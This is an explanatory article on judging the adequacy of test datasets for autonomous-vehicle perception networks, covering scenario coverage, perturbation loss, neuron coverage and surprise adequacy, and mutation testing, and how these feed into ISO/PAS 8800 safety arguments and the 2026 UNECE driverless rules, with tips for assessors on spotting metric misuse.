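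| Test images | Error measured | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Missed stop signs (FNR) | 3.33% | – |
| Synthetic snow | Missed stop signs (FNR) | 32.6% | 7.9% |
| Crafted noise | Other signs taken for stop signs | 25.82% | About 22% |
| Missing neuron combinations | Missed stop signs (FNR) | 98.33% | – |

The monitor compares the pattern of active neurons with patterns from the training data. It seems to work well in snow, but the 7.9 percent miss rate applies only to the images it accepted, and Sahu and Carlan do not report how many it rejected. The component missed about 33 of every 100 snowy stop signs. Even if the monitor rejected only signs that the component would have missed, it had to reject a minimum of about 27 of every 100 to bring the miss rate among the rest down to 7.9 percent.

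The monitor therefore doesn't increase the number of stop signs that the component recognises. At least 32.6 percent of the snowy signs still go unrecognised, either because the component misses them or because the monitor rejects the image. In most of these cases the monitor gives a warning, which helps only if the vehicle can respond safely, for example by slowing down. How often the monitor rejects clear images also matters, because a vehicle that often slowed down unnecessarily would be of little use. The monitor made hardly any difference against crafted noise.

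The most dramatic figure, 98.33 percent, is probably the least informative, because images built to produce unusual neuron activity may no longer look like stop signs. The paper describes no check that a person could still recognise them.

### Railway tracks

The second component assigns a class to every pixel in images taken from trains and trams, so that an autonomous train can find its track. Sahu and Carlan trained it on 4,200 images from the RailSem19 dataset and tested it on 1,000 others. Its mIoU was 57.68 percent.

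For scenario coverage, the researchers chose labels such as "road", "human" and "traffic light", along with the weather. The dataset covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs. But the only weather labels were sunny, cloudy and rainy. When they added synthetic fog to all the test images, the mIoU fell to 43.87 percent.

The coverage calculation did not reveal this gap because it only counts listed conditions, and fog was not listed. Adding fog to the list would have lowered the percentage only slightly. If fog were a fourth weather value and the other categories were the 20 object labels in the paper, each either present or absent, fog would add 40 pairs. Even if the dataset contained none of those pairs, coverage would still be 712 out of 754, or 94 percent.

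Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the mIoU far more than fog did, from about 58 percent to under 5 percent. The network had failed almost completely, since a program that gave every pixel the same class would score about 2.5 percent if there were 20 classes and that class filled half of each image. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a person could still make out the scene easily with this much noise. The result shows a serious weakness, although the train's own camera may never produce noise this strong.

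The two experiments do not clearly separate the two measures. In the results for the railway component, fog counts towards scenario coverage and noise towards perturbation loss, but in both cases the researchers altered all the test images and ran the network again. For stop signs, the table lists snow under perturbation loss, but according to the text, the snow was meant to increase scenario coverage.

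### What a fall in performance proves

In step 3, a fall in performance counts as a sign that the added data are useful, but almost any damage to an image makes a network perform worse. If a team painted every image black, the component would miss every stop sign, and the black images would count as the best possible addition. A fall in performance shows that the new data are difficult, but not that the vehicle will ever encounter anything like them.

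Sahu and Carlan are aware of this, and write that a team should check whether crafted noise could occur within the ODD and filter the tool's suggestions by how likely they are in real life. Their example of a doubtful suggestion is sunshine with snow and a rainbow. But this check is not one of the four steps, and the experiments don't include it. It belongs before step 3, because a large fall in performance makes it tempting to keep the data even if the conditions they show are unrealistic.

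The rule can also remove data the team needs. Suppose a developer retrains the stop-sign component on snowy images until it misses only 3 percent of signs in snow. New snowy test images would no longer lower the score, so a team that strictly applied the minimum fall would discard them. The dataset would again have no snowy images, and the team would lose its evidence that the retraining had worked. If the team keeps only difficult data, the overall score no longer estimates performance on the road. It would be safer to use step 3 to decide where to collect more data, and to keep easy images of any condition the ODD requires.

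Sahu and Carlan also did not compare their additions with an equal number of randomly chosen recordings. This comparison matters because, in the software tradition they draw on, defect-based testing is recommended where random testing doesn't find enough defects, and a good test case is by definition cost-effective. Another thousand ordinary railway images would probably have left the mIoU near 58 percent, but they might have included a fallen tree or an unusual signal that was absent from the network's training data. If the network failed on a few such images, the average would barely change, even though each failure would be a new fault. The extra misses in synthetic snow, by contrast, may all have the same cause.

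The researchers altered existing images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones. They describe this as a stand-in for collecting real images on a test track or in service, and say that more research is needed on whether synthetic data can be used. As the previous section showed, synthetic fog can be a poor guide to real fog. The results therefore show that the procedure can be carried out, but not how large the weakness is in real snow or fog.

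Sahu and Carlan also acknowledge that their procedure is only as good as the measures a team chooses. They suggest that a different method, from *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019), would have produced a better test dataset than the toolbox's neuron measure. That method divides the network's feature space (the numbers the network uses internally to describe an image) into regions and looks for test images near their centres and boundaries. Sahu and Carlan did not test this suggestion, so it is still unclear how a team should choose between measures.

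### How to test a measure of adequacy

To justify relying on a measure, researchers would have to show that test datasets with higher scores expose more faults. The datasets need to be the same size, because a larger dataset tends to have both higher coverage and more errors. They also need to count distinct faults rather than errors. Suppose two test datasets have 200 images each. On the first, a detector makes 20 errors, all involving pedestrians hidden by the same type of bus shelter. On the second, it makes eight errors, which involve low sun, cyclists, wet roads and reflections in shop windows. Developers learn more from the second dataset, although its error rate is lower.

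Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, carried out a test of this kind on image classifiers. They counted faults in three stages:

1. They collected the images that a network classified wrongly and used a second, standard network to describe each one as a list of numbers.
2. They added the correct class and the wrong answer to each description.
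3. They grouped similar descriptions into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault.

For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, clustering reduced 2,880 wrong answers to 187 faults, not counting images that fitted no cluster.

A cluster is only an estimate of a fault, since two images can look alike and still be misclassified for different reasons. To support the method, Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks became significantly more accurate after retraining with images from the clusters. But extra training on difficult images might have helped even if the clusters were poor. The distinction between errors and faults mattered in their own preliminary experiments, where none of the measures they tried correlated significantly with the plain error rate.

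*WM-Cov* applies similar accounting to simulated driving. It separates valid failures from duplicates and simulator artefacts, and suggests stopping when new runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure rate is precise enough. A team could use the same rule for a perception dataset. If the last hundred recordings filled few cells and produced no new kind of miss, the next hundred from the same source will probably add little too.

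### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Many researchers have tried to measure test datasets by what happens inside the network. Neuron coverage, described in the first section, counts the neurons that at least one test input activates. A stricter version divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into intervals and counts how many intervals the test inputs reach. Other measures count the neurons whose outputs go beyond that range, or those that are among the most active in their layer for at least one input.

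Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test input is compared with the training data. An image of a snowy road, for example, would probably be unusual for a network trained on images from California. For each input, the researchers record the activity of selected neurons. They then estimate how likely that activity would be in the training data, or calculate its distance from the activity that training inputs produced. To calculate surprise coverage, they divide the range of surprise values into intervals and count how many contain a test input.

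Pei and colleagues' earlier comparison shows that neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage, but it is not evidence that a dataset with higher neuron coverage exposes more faults.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested that directly. They drew 60 random test sets of each size and calculated the correlation between each measure and the number of faults. They also included geometric diversity, a measure that doesn't require running the tested network. It treats the description of each image as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and calculates the volume that the arrows span. Similar images point in similar directions and so span little volume. For one classifier of handwritten digits, LeNet-1, the correlations were:

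| Images per test set | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage | Surprise coverage (likelihood) | Surprise coverage (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| 300 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.25 |
| 400 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

For the first digit classifier, only the correlations for geometric diversity were statistically significant. The pattern was similar for a second digit classifier, a network for photographs and one for pictures of clothes. Across all four networks, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 for geometric diversity and from −0.22 to 0.29 for neuron coverage. Those for neuron coverage were significant in two of 20 cases, when about one would be expected by chance.

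Even geometric diversity only weakly predicts how many faults a test set will expose. With a correlation of 0.33, the more diverse of two random test sets of the same size will expose more faults only about six times out of ten. The correlation may also be biased, because the researchers used the same standard network to calculate diversity and to form the clusters. A diverse set might therefore contain more clusters whether or not they represent faults. The researchers checked this on two networks by clustering all the test images, including those classified correctly. The number of these general clusters in a test set had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, which makes the bias less likely.

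Other studies also give little support to neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) separates generated test images that raise coverage from those that don't, and cites several earlier studies that cast doubt on coverage as a guide for generating tests. A study led by Harel-Canada found that trying to raise neuron coverage could produce less natural images, and that coverage could even correlate negatively with fault detection, in which case a team that selected data by neuron coverage would do worse than one that ignored it.

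### A disputed improvement

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a replacement called neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and how they vary together. It reports that NLC is closely related to a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both the measure and the evidence. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had earlier helped to develop surprise adequacy, a competing measure, but readers can check their main objection with simple arithmetic.

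If two test images produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the original images. NLC avoids this by ignoring any addition that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42 percent below the highest.

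They argue that a coverage measure should never fall when a team adds tests, not depend on the order of the tests, and have a known maximum. Scenario coverage meets all three conditions for a fixed list of categories. Perturbation loss does not meet the first, because adding images on which the network is robust lowers the average. Perturbation loss is therefore unsuitable for ranking test datasets by adequacy, though it may be useful for finding weaknesses in a network.

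Kim and colleagues also object to equating coverage with the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only unusual cases may expose many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves out ordinary situations. Most studies of neuron coverage also use crafted noise as their only kind of fault. A measure may respond strongly to crafted noise without helping to find the natural images that a network gets wrong.

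They recommend testing measures against real or deliberately inserted faults. In mutation testing, researchers create faulty versions of a network, called mutants, for example by changing its training. A test set "kills" a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original network. In a small trial with 101 mutants, ordinary CIFAR-10 test images killed 44. Versions of these images with crafted noise, too weak to change the original network's answers, killed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result contradicts the NLC study's assumption that such images must be worse.

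### Evidence for combination coverage

The measure most similar to scenario coverage in this research is input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa introduced in 2023. Like k-projection coverage, it counts combinations of values, but its categories come from a neural network. This network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each image into a few numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. Ideally, each number corresponds to one visible feature, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. The researchers divide the range of each number into intervals and count the combinations of intervals that occur in the test set.

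Kim and colleagues describe the correlation between this measure and fault detection as strong. This is the most encouraging result for combination coverage, but they are summarising the original study and did not repeat it. Sahu and Carlan mention later work from the same group that uses missing combinations to generate rare test images that reveal faults. They consider it a good replacement for the neuron measure in their own procedure.

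It is uncertain how far this supports categories chosen by a person. Learned features may follow whatever varies most in the images, while a team's list may include distinctions that don't affect the network. But *TEASMA* (2023) explains that the method works only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data, and this disadvantage matters more for a perception test. If those data contain no fog, there will be no cell for fog, and the test set can reach full coverage without it. An empty cell is also harder to fill, because a driver can set out to record a rainy night but not a high value of a learned feature.

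*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) studies whether combination coverage can predict a classifier's errors, and notes that other researchers have criticised its use in deep learning. Predicting the error rate on new data would help a team decide whether to trust a network on that data, but it doesn't show that a test set with more combinations exposes more distinct faults.

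Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, report a strong correlation between their own measures and the number of failures in simulated driving, where a scenario is again a sequence of events. Their program selects the features, such as those describing the traffic, that best predict whether a scenario ends safely, and arranges all the scenarios on a flat map. The area the scenarios occupy measures the variety of the test suite, and the area with mostly failures measures the variety of the failures. Other measures of diversity had weak, inconsistent or no correlation with the number of failures.

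In this result, the map and the number of failures are not independent. The program uses the test outcomes to choose the features and draw the map, and the researchers then compare the map with the number of failures in those same outcomes, so a larger area of failures would be expected to go with more failures. The method also requires a team to run many tests before it can calculate anything, whereas scenario coverage needs only labels. The method may still help a team see which kinds of scenario it has neglected, but the result is not evidence that covering more combinations of weather and light would expose more perception faults.

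### Trying the comparison on a team's own component

A team can run such a comparison itself, though the available software covers only part of it. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines neuron coverage, surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage and mutation testing. The paper cites interviews in which practitioners described existing tools as difficult to use. It does not compare how many faults the measures expose. The program has no measure for categories labelled by people, so a team would have to add scenario coverage as a new module.

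Mutation testing suits this purpose because the team knows what the fault is. For example, it could train a second version of its pedestrian detector without any images of rainy nights. Suppose the original detector misses 20 percent of pedestrians on rainy nights and the mutant misses 50 percent. The two invented datasets used earlier to compare the mix of conditions had 200 images each, with 6 rainy nights in the original dataset and 50 in the rebalanced one:

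| | Original dataset | Rebalanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with 42 images required per condition | 65% | 100% |
| Expected rainy-night misses, original detector | 1.2 | 10 |
| Expected rainy-night misses, mutant | 3 | 25 |

The difference between one miss and three in the original dataset could easily be chance, but the difference between 10 and 25 in the rebalanced dataset would be hard to overlook. In this case, the dataset with higher coverage is better at exposing the fault.

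The example favours scenario coverage, however, because the inserted fault matches one of the categories. A fair trial would also include faults unrelated to the categories, such as a detector trained without images of people carrying umbrellas or pushing bicycles. The team should choose these faults before it looks at the coverage table, preferably by asking someone who did not write the categories. It could then test whether datasets built by filling empty cells expose more mutants than random datasets of the same size.

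## Putting the results into a safety argument

A safety argument connects a claim about a system to evidence, through reasoning that someone outside the team can check. The claim might be that a detector misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres throughout its ODD. Test results are the evidence, and the team has to explain why results from a few thousand recordings should hold on roads nobody has recorded. Engineers often call the complete argument for a vehicle its safety case. Scenario coverage and perturbation loss are evidence, so neither figure can justify a decision until the team has written down the claim it supports.

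### Where the toolbox places each measure

Cheng and colleagues drew such an argument for nn-dependability-kit in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which claims are goals, reasoning steps are strategies and pieces of evidence are solutions. The top goal is that the neural network functions correctly. The strategy is to argue for correctness in each phase of the network's life, from data preparation to operation. The two measures support goals in different phases:

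| | Scenario coverage | Perturbation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Data preparation | Testing and generalization |
| Claim | The collected data cover all operating scenarios | The network generalizes to inputs with known perturbations, such as haze or noise |
| Assumptions | The list has every condition that matters, the labels are right, k is large enough, and each cell has enough recordings | Perturbations and severities resemble those in service, the correct labels still apply, and the tested network is the one in the vehicle |

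Cheng and colleagues assume throughout the argument that the software and hardware have no faults. They also note that their diagram may be incomplete. A team should add the assumptions in the last row to the diagram, because each measure supports its claim only if those assumptions are true. For example, the railway dataset in the previous section covered almost every pair on its list, but the list did not include fog.

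The claim about coverage is also too strong. Covering every pair can't show that the data cover all operating scenarios, and Cheng and colleagues call the result "a relative form of completeness". The evidence could support a weaker claim, such as "Every allowed pair of values on version 3 of the category list occurs in at least 42 independent recordings." An assessor can check that by counting. The team then needs a separate claim that version 3 of the list is good enough, with a hazard analysis as evidence.

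### What the ISO standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a working camera can't pick out a pedestrian in fog. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends that standard to AI. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so it offers principles for building a separate safety argument for each project.

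*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, lists many of the specification's requirements. Developers have to look for gaps in a dataset that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce those gaps. Every test case needs a pass/fail criterion. If the component meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space, the developers have to report this to the people responsible for the whole system.

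The requirements that Hawkins lists include linking dataset requirements to safety requirements, but none specifies a coverage measure or a minimum percentage. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that the link between dataset and safety requirements must work in both directions, so an assessor who finds an empty cell should be able to look up which safety requirement it affects.

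*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by engineers at Qualcomm, explains that a complete dataset under ISO/PAS 8800 has to cover the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations. Scenario coverage and perturbation loss can therefore both provide evidence of completeness, but the team has to choose the measures and set the limits. ISO 21448 leaves a similar choice open. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the frameworks that treat robustness as important but do not specify how to identify the full range of degraded conditions.

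### From a missed stop sign to a limit on fog

Hawkins's example is a camera-based detector for traffic signs. For stop signs, the chain from the hazard to the test result looks like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The vehicle misses a stop sign and does not stop |
| Vehicle-level limit | A permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component requirement | Correct detection in 95% of frames with a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres |
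| Machine learning requirement | An mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs, under all listed conditions |
| Dataset requirement | Samples of every viable combination of those conditions |
| Dataset check | Too few images with heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones |
| Test result | The mAP stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5 |
| Possible consequence | The system may operate only up to a certain level of fog |

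The 80-metre distance depends on the vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking. The detector only has to reach 95 percent because the camera sees each sign in many frames, and the vehicle can still stop in time if the detector misses the sign in a few of them.

A detector can meet the machine learning requirement of 0.90 mAP without meeting the component requirement of detection in 95 percent of frames. Suppose it finds the stop sign in 90 percent of frames and never reports one that isn't there. Its average precision is 0.90, but it misses the sign in 10 percent of frames, and the component requirement allows only 5. Hawkins writes that the team has to justify the 0.90 against the component requirements. It would be simpler to measure the miss rate directly, at the detection threshold the vehicle will use.

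The dataset requirement is demanding. Rain, fog and glare have four values each, and ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the conditions present for all classes of sign. With the 43 classes in the original data, that makes 74,304 combinations, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. A requirement to cover every pair of values from different conditions would be easier to meet, since there are only 183 such pairs.

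For the final test, people who had not worked on the detector built a separate dataset. They added images of conditions at the extremes of each range and of combinations that drivers or earlier systems find difficult, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Pair coverage could miss this combination because it involves three conditions, so it makes sense to add it by hand.

The haze result cannot be used yet, because a haze level of 0.5 is only a setting in an image-processing program. The team would first have to find the matching visibility in metres and check it against real fog. Until then, the team cannot tell whether the detector meets its requirement in "high" fog, the strongest value on Hawkins's list, or how to word a restriction.

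### Dataset requirements that can fail

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* gives examples of dataset requirements with clear criteria. One requires at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. Another requires at least 10,000 labeled images for training and validation. In the test for this requirement, a dataset of 11,000 images fails because 1,500 of them are unlabeled.

Checks like these catch labelling mistakes, but they don't test whether the data covers different driving conditions. A dataset of 2,200 sunny frames would pass, and if the frames came from scenes like those in nuScenes, with 40 labelled frames each, it would contain only 55 scenes. Another requirement excludes labelled pedestrians who are more than 70 percent hidden. This limit is easy to test, but it removes the hardest pedestrians from the data. The team would need to show that another part of the vehicle handles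 them, or that the detector doesn't need to find them yet.

In the method of Shahbeigi and colleagues, a team lists ways in which a camera's image can degrade, gives each a few states, and writes out the allowed combinations as rows in a grid. Each row defines the conditions under which a performance requirement applies, such as detecting pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. One example grid covers problems that arise in use, including scratches, dirt and a displaced camera. Excluding some combinations reduces it from 144 rows to 108.

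An assessor can then see where a requirement applies and which rows have test results. However, the paper splits the causes of degradation into five grids. Scratches on the lens are in one and low light is in another, so no row combines the two. Joining all five grids would produce more than 80 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the question of which rows matter most to future work, and they don't test the method on a detector. Covering pairs across the grids would be one way to keep the number of rows manageable.

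### What changed in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case and a safety management system. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, expects it to enter into force in January 2027. The forum adopted the same rules under a second agreement, which includes the United States and China. China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

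These rules make the written argument more important, but they don't appear to set a target for perception datasets. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative said in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Guidance on individual paragraphs takes a similar approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes an April proposal on testing the vehicle's fallback response. The proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios (here, driving situations that develop over time) and justify how many they tested, but it drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. Manufacturers can still use such methods, and assessors can still ask for them.

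WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the whole vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins uses a similar standard for stop signs in fog, but reports only whether the detector reaches an mAP of 0.90. To test the comparison with humans, a team could show people the same foggy images and count how many signs they miss.

### Where a target value comes from

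The team has to derive the perception component's target from a limit for the whole vehicle. Suppose the limit from a safety analysis is one missed stop sign per 100,000 miles, and the vehicle passes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles. It may then miss one of the 5,000 signs it passes in 100,000 miles, or 0.02 percent. To show that the camera alone meets this limit, the team would need to test it on about 15,000 independent signs without a miss.

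Few teams could collect that many for each condition, so the argument also has to rely on other parts of the vehicle. If a map supplies 99 percent of the signs that the camera misses, the detector can be allowed to miss 2 percent, and testing it on 149 signs without a miss is enough to support that rate. The team then has to justify the 99 percent. A temporary stop sign at roadworks might be missing from the map and partly hidden by a digger, so the map and the camera would fail together.

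The limit also has to apply to signs rather than frames. Suppose a detector finds 97 of 100 signs in every frame where they appear and never finds the other three. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector is right in 97 percent of the frames and meets Hawkins's requirement of 95 percent. But it misses 3 percent of the signs, which is more than the 2 percent allowed here.

Once the team has a limit on the miss rate, it can work out how many recordings each pair of conditions needs. It can apply the same limit to images perturbed with the strongest fog or rain in which the vehicle may drive. The dataset meets the coverage target when every required pair has enough recordings. If a pair has too few, the team collects more or restricts the vehicle's operation.

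A target such as "95 percent pair coverage" doesn't follow from any of this. With Hawkins's list, a dataset reaches 95 percent if it covers 174 of the 183 pairs. The nine missing pairs could all involve high fog, combined with any rain, bright or dark surroundings, an obscured sign or a damaged one. Every image with high fog would then show an intact, unobscured sign in normal light without rain. The team could raise the figure to 98 percent by adding five yes-or-no categories that the dataset already covers, such as whether a bus is in view, without testing the detector on an obscured sign in high fog.

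### An entry for an assessor

The following invented entry is for a pedestrian detector like the extended SMIRK example, limited to distances up to 50 metres. The requirement is a miss rate of at most 7 percent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Category list 3, test dataset 5, network 12 |
| Categories | Weather (clear, rain, fog), light (day, dusk, night), road surface (dry, wet), pedestrian (woman, man, boy, road worker), movement (standing, crossing, along the road) |
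| Exclusions | Rain on a dry road, because labellers use "rain" only once the road is wet |
| k | 2, which gives 88 allowed pairs |
| Required count | 42 independent real recordings per pair if the detector misses nobody, 66 if it misses one |
| Counts | 86 pairs meet the requirement; a separate file lists every count |
| Short cell | Boy at night: 30 recordings without a miss, because few children were out after dark |
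| Empty cell | Fog at night: no suitable weather during the recording period |

The next table has the results for the perturbations. Each percentage is a miss rate, and the number in brackets is the perturbation loss.

| Images | Adults | Boys | Road workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, unaltered | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Day, synthetic fog, 300 m visibility | 2% (0.05) | 4% (0.09) | 2% (0.04) |
| Day, synthetic fog, 150 m visibility | 3% (0.08) | 11% (0.22) | 4% (0.08) |
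| Night, unaltered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Night, added sensor noise | 3% (0.06) | 5% (0.10) | 4% (0.07) |

The entry ends with the decision. The vehicle may not drive in fog at night. Until a new version of the detector does better with children, the vehicle may drive in fog by day only if visibility is at least 300 metres. The team must also record at least 12 more boys at night before the vehicle may drive in the dark. If the standard were one recording per cell, this dataset would have 99 percent pair coverage, and someone who saw only that figure would not know that these restrictions were needed.

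A restriction works only if the vehicle can follow it. If the vehicle can't measure visibility, it can't apply a 300-metre visibility limit, and the team would have to exclude fog altogether or add a sensor. The assessor should also ask how closely the synthetic fog matches the team's real daytime fog recordings.

### Common misuses and how to spot them

The easiest way to raise a coverage figure is to delete difficult conditions from the list. If the team in the example removed "fog" from the weather category, 12 pairs would disappear, including the empty one, and coverage would rise from 99 to 100 percent. An assessor can catch this by comparing the category list with the ODD and with earlier versions of the list. Removing fog is legitimate if the vehicle will no longer operate in fog. Otherwise, the team should calculate the new dataset's coverage with the old list.

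Tuning on the test dataset is harder to detect because the figures look normal. Suppose developers compare 20 versions of a detector on the same 100 images. Each version has a true miss rate of 10 percent for pedestrians, and their errors are independent. There is a 70 percent chance that at least one version misses five or fewer of the 100, and reporting that result would make the detector look at least twice as good as it is. The assessor should ask for a log of every run on the test dataset and of the changes that followed. A stronger check is to test the final version once on recordings that the developers have never seen. If it does much worse there, the earlier score was probably too good.

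The training and test data can also overlap unintentionally. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes research on road-mapping datasets, including nuScenes, whose training and test parts often cover the same places. When researchers separated the parts by location, performance dropped significantly. An assessor can compare the locations, dates and drive numbers of the two parts, and use image similarity software to look for near-duplicates.

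A single average can hide a failure that the team has already measured. Suppose the foggy images at 150 metres visibility in the example show 600 adults, 100 boys and 100 road workers. The detector misses 33 of these 800 people, or about 4 percent, which is well below the limit of 7 percent even though it misses 11 percent of the boys. The assessor should ask for the miss rate for the worst class in each condition and the number of people behind each figure. If the team can't produce these figures from its stored results, it probably never checked the results by class.

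A team can also drop or weaken perturbations after seeing the results, until the detector passes. The team should therefore write and date the list of perturbations and severities before the first test, and record a reason for each later change. The assessor can rerun a few tests at the limits of the ODD, which also shows whether the figures come from the version of the network that will go into the vehicle.
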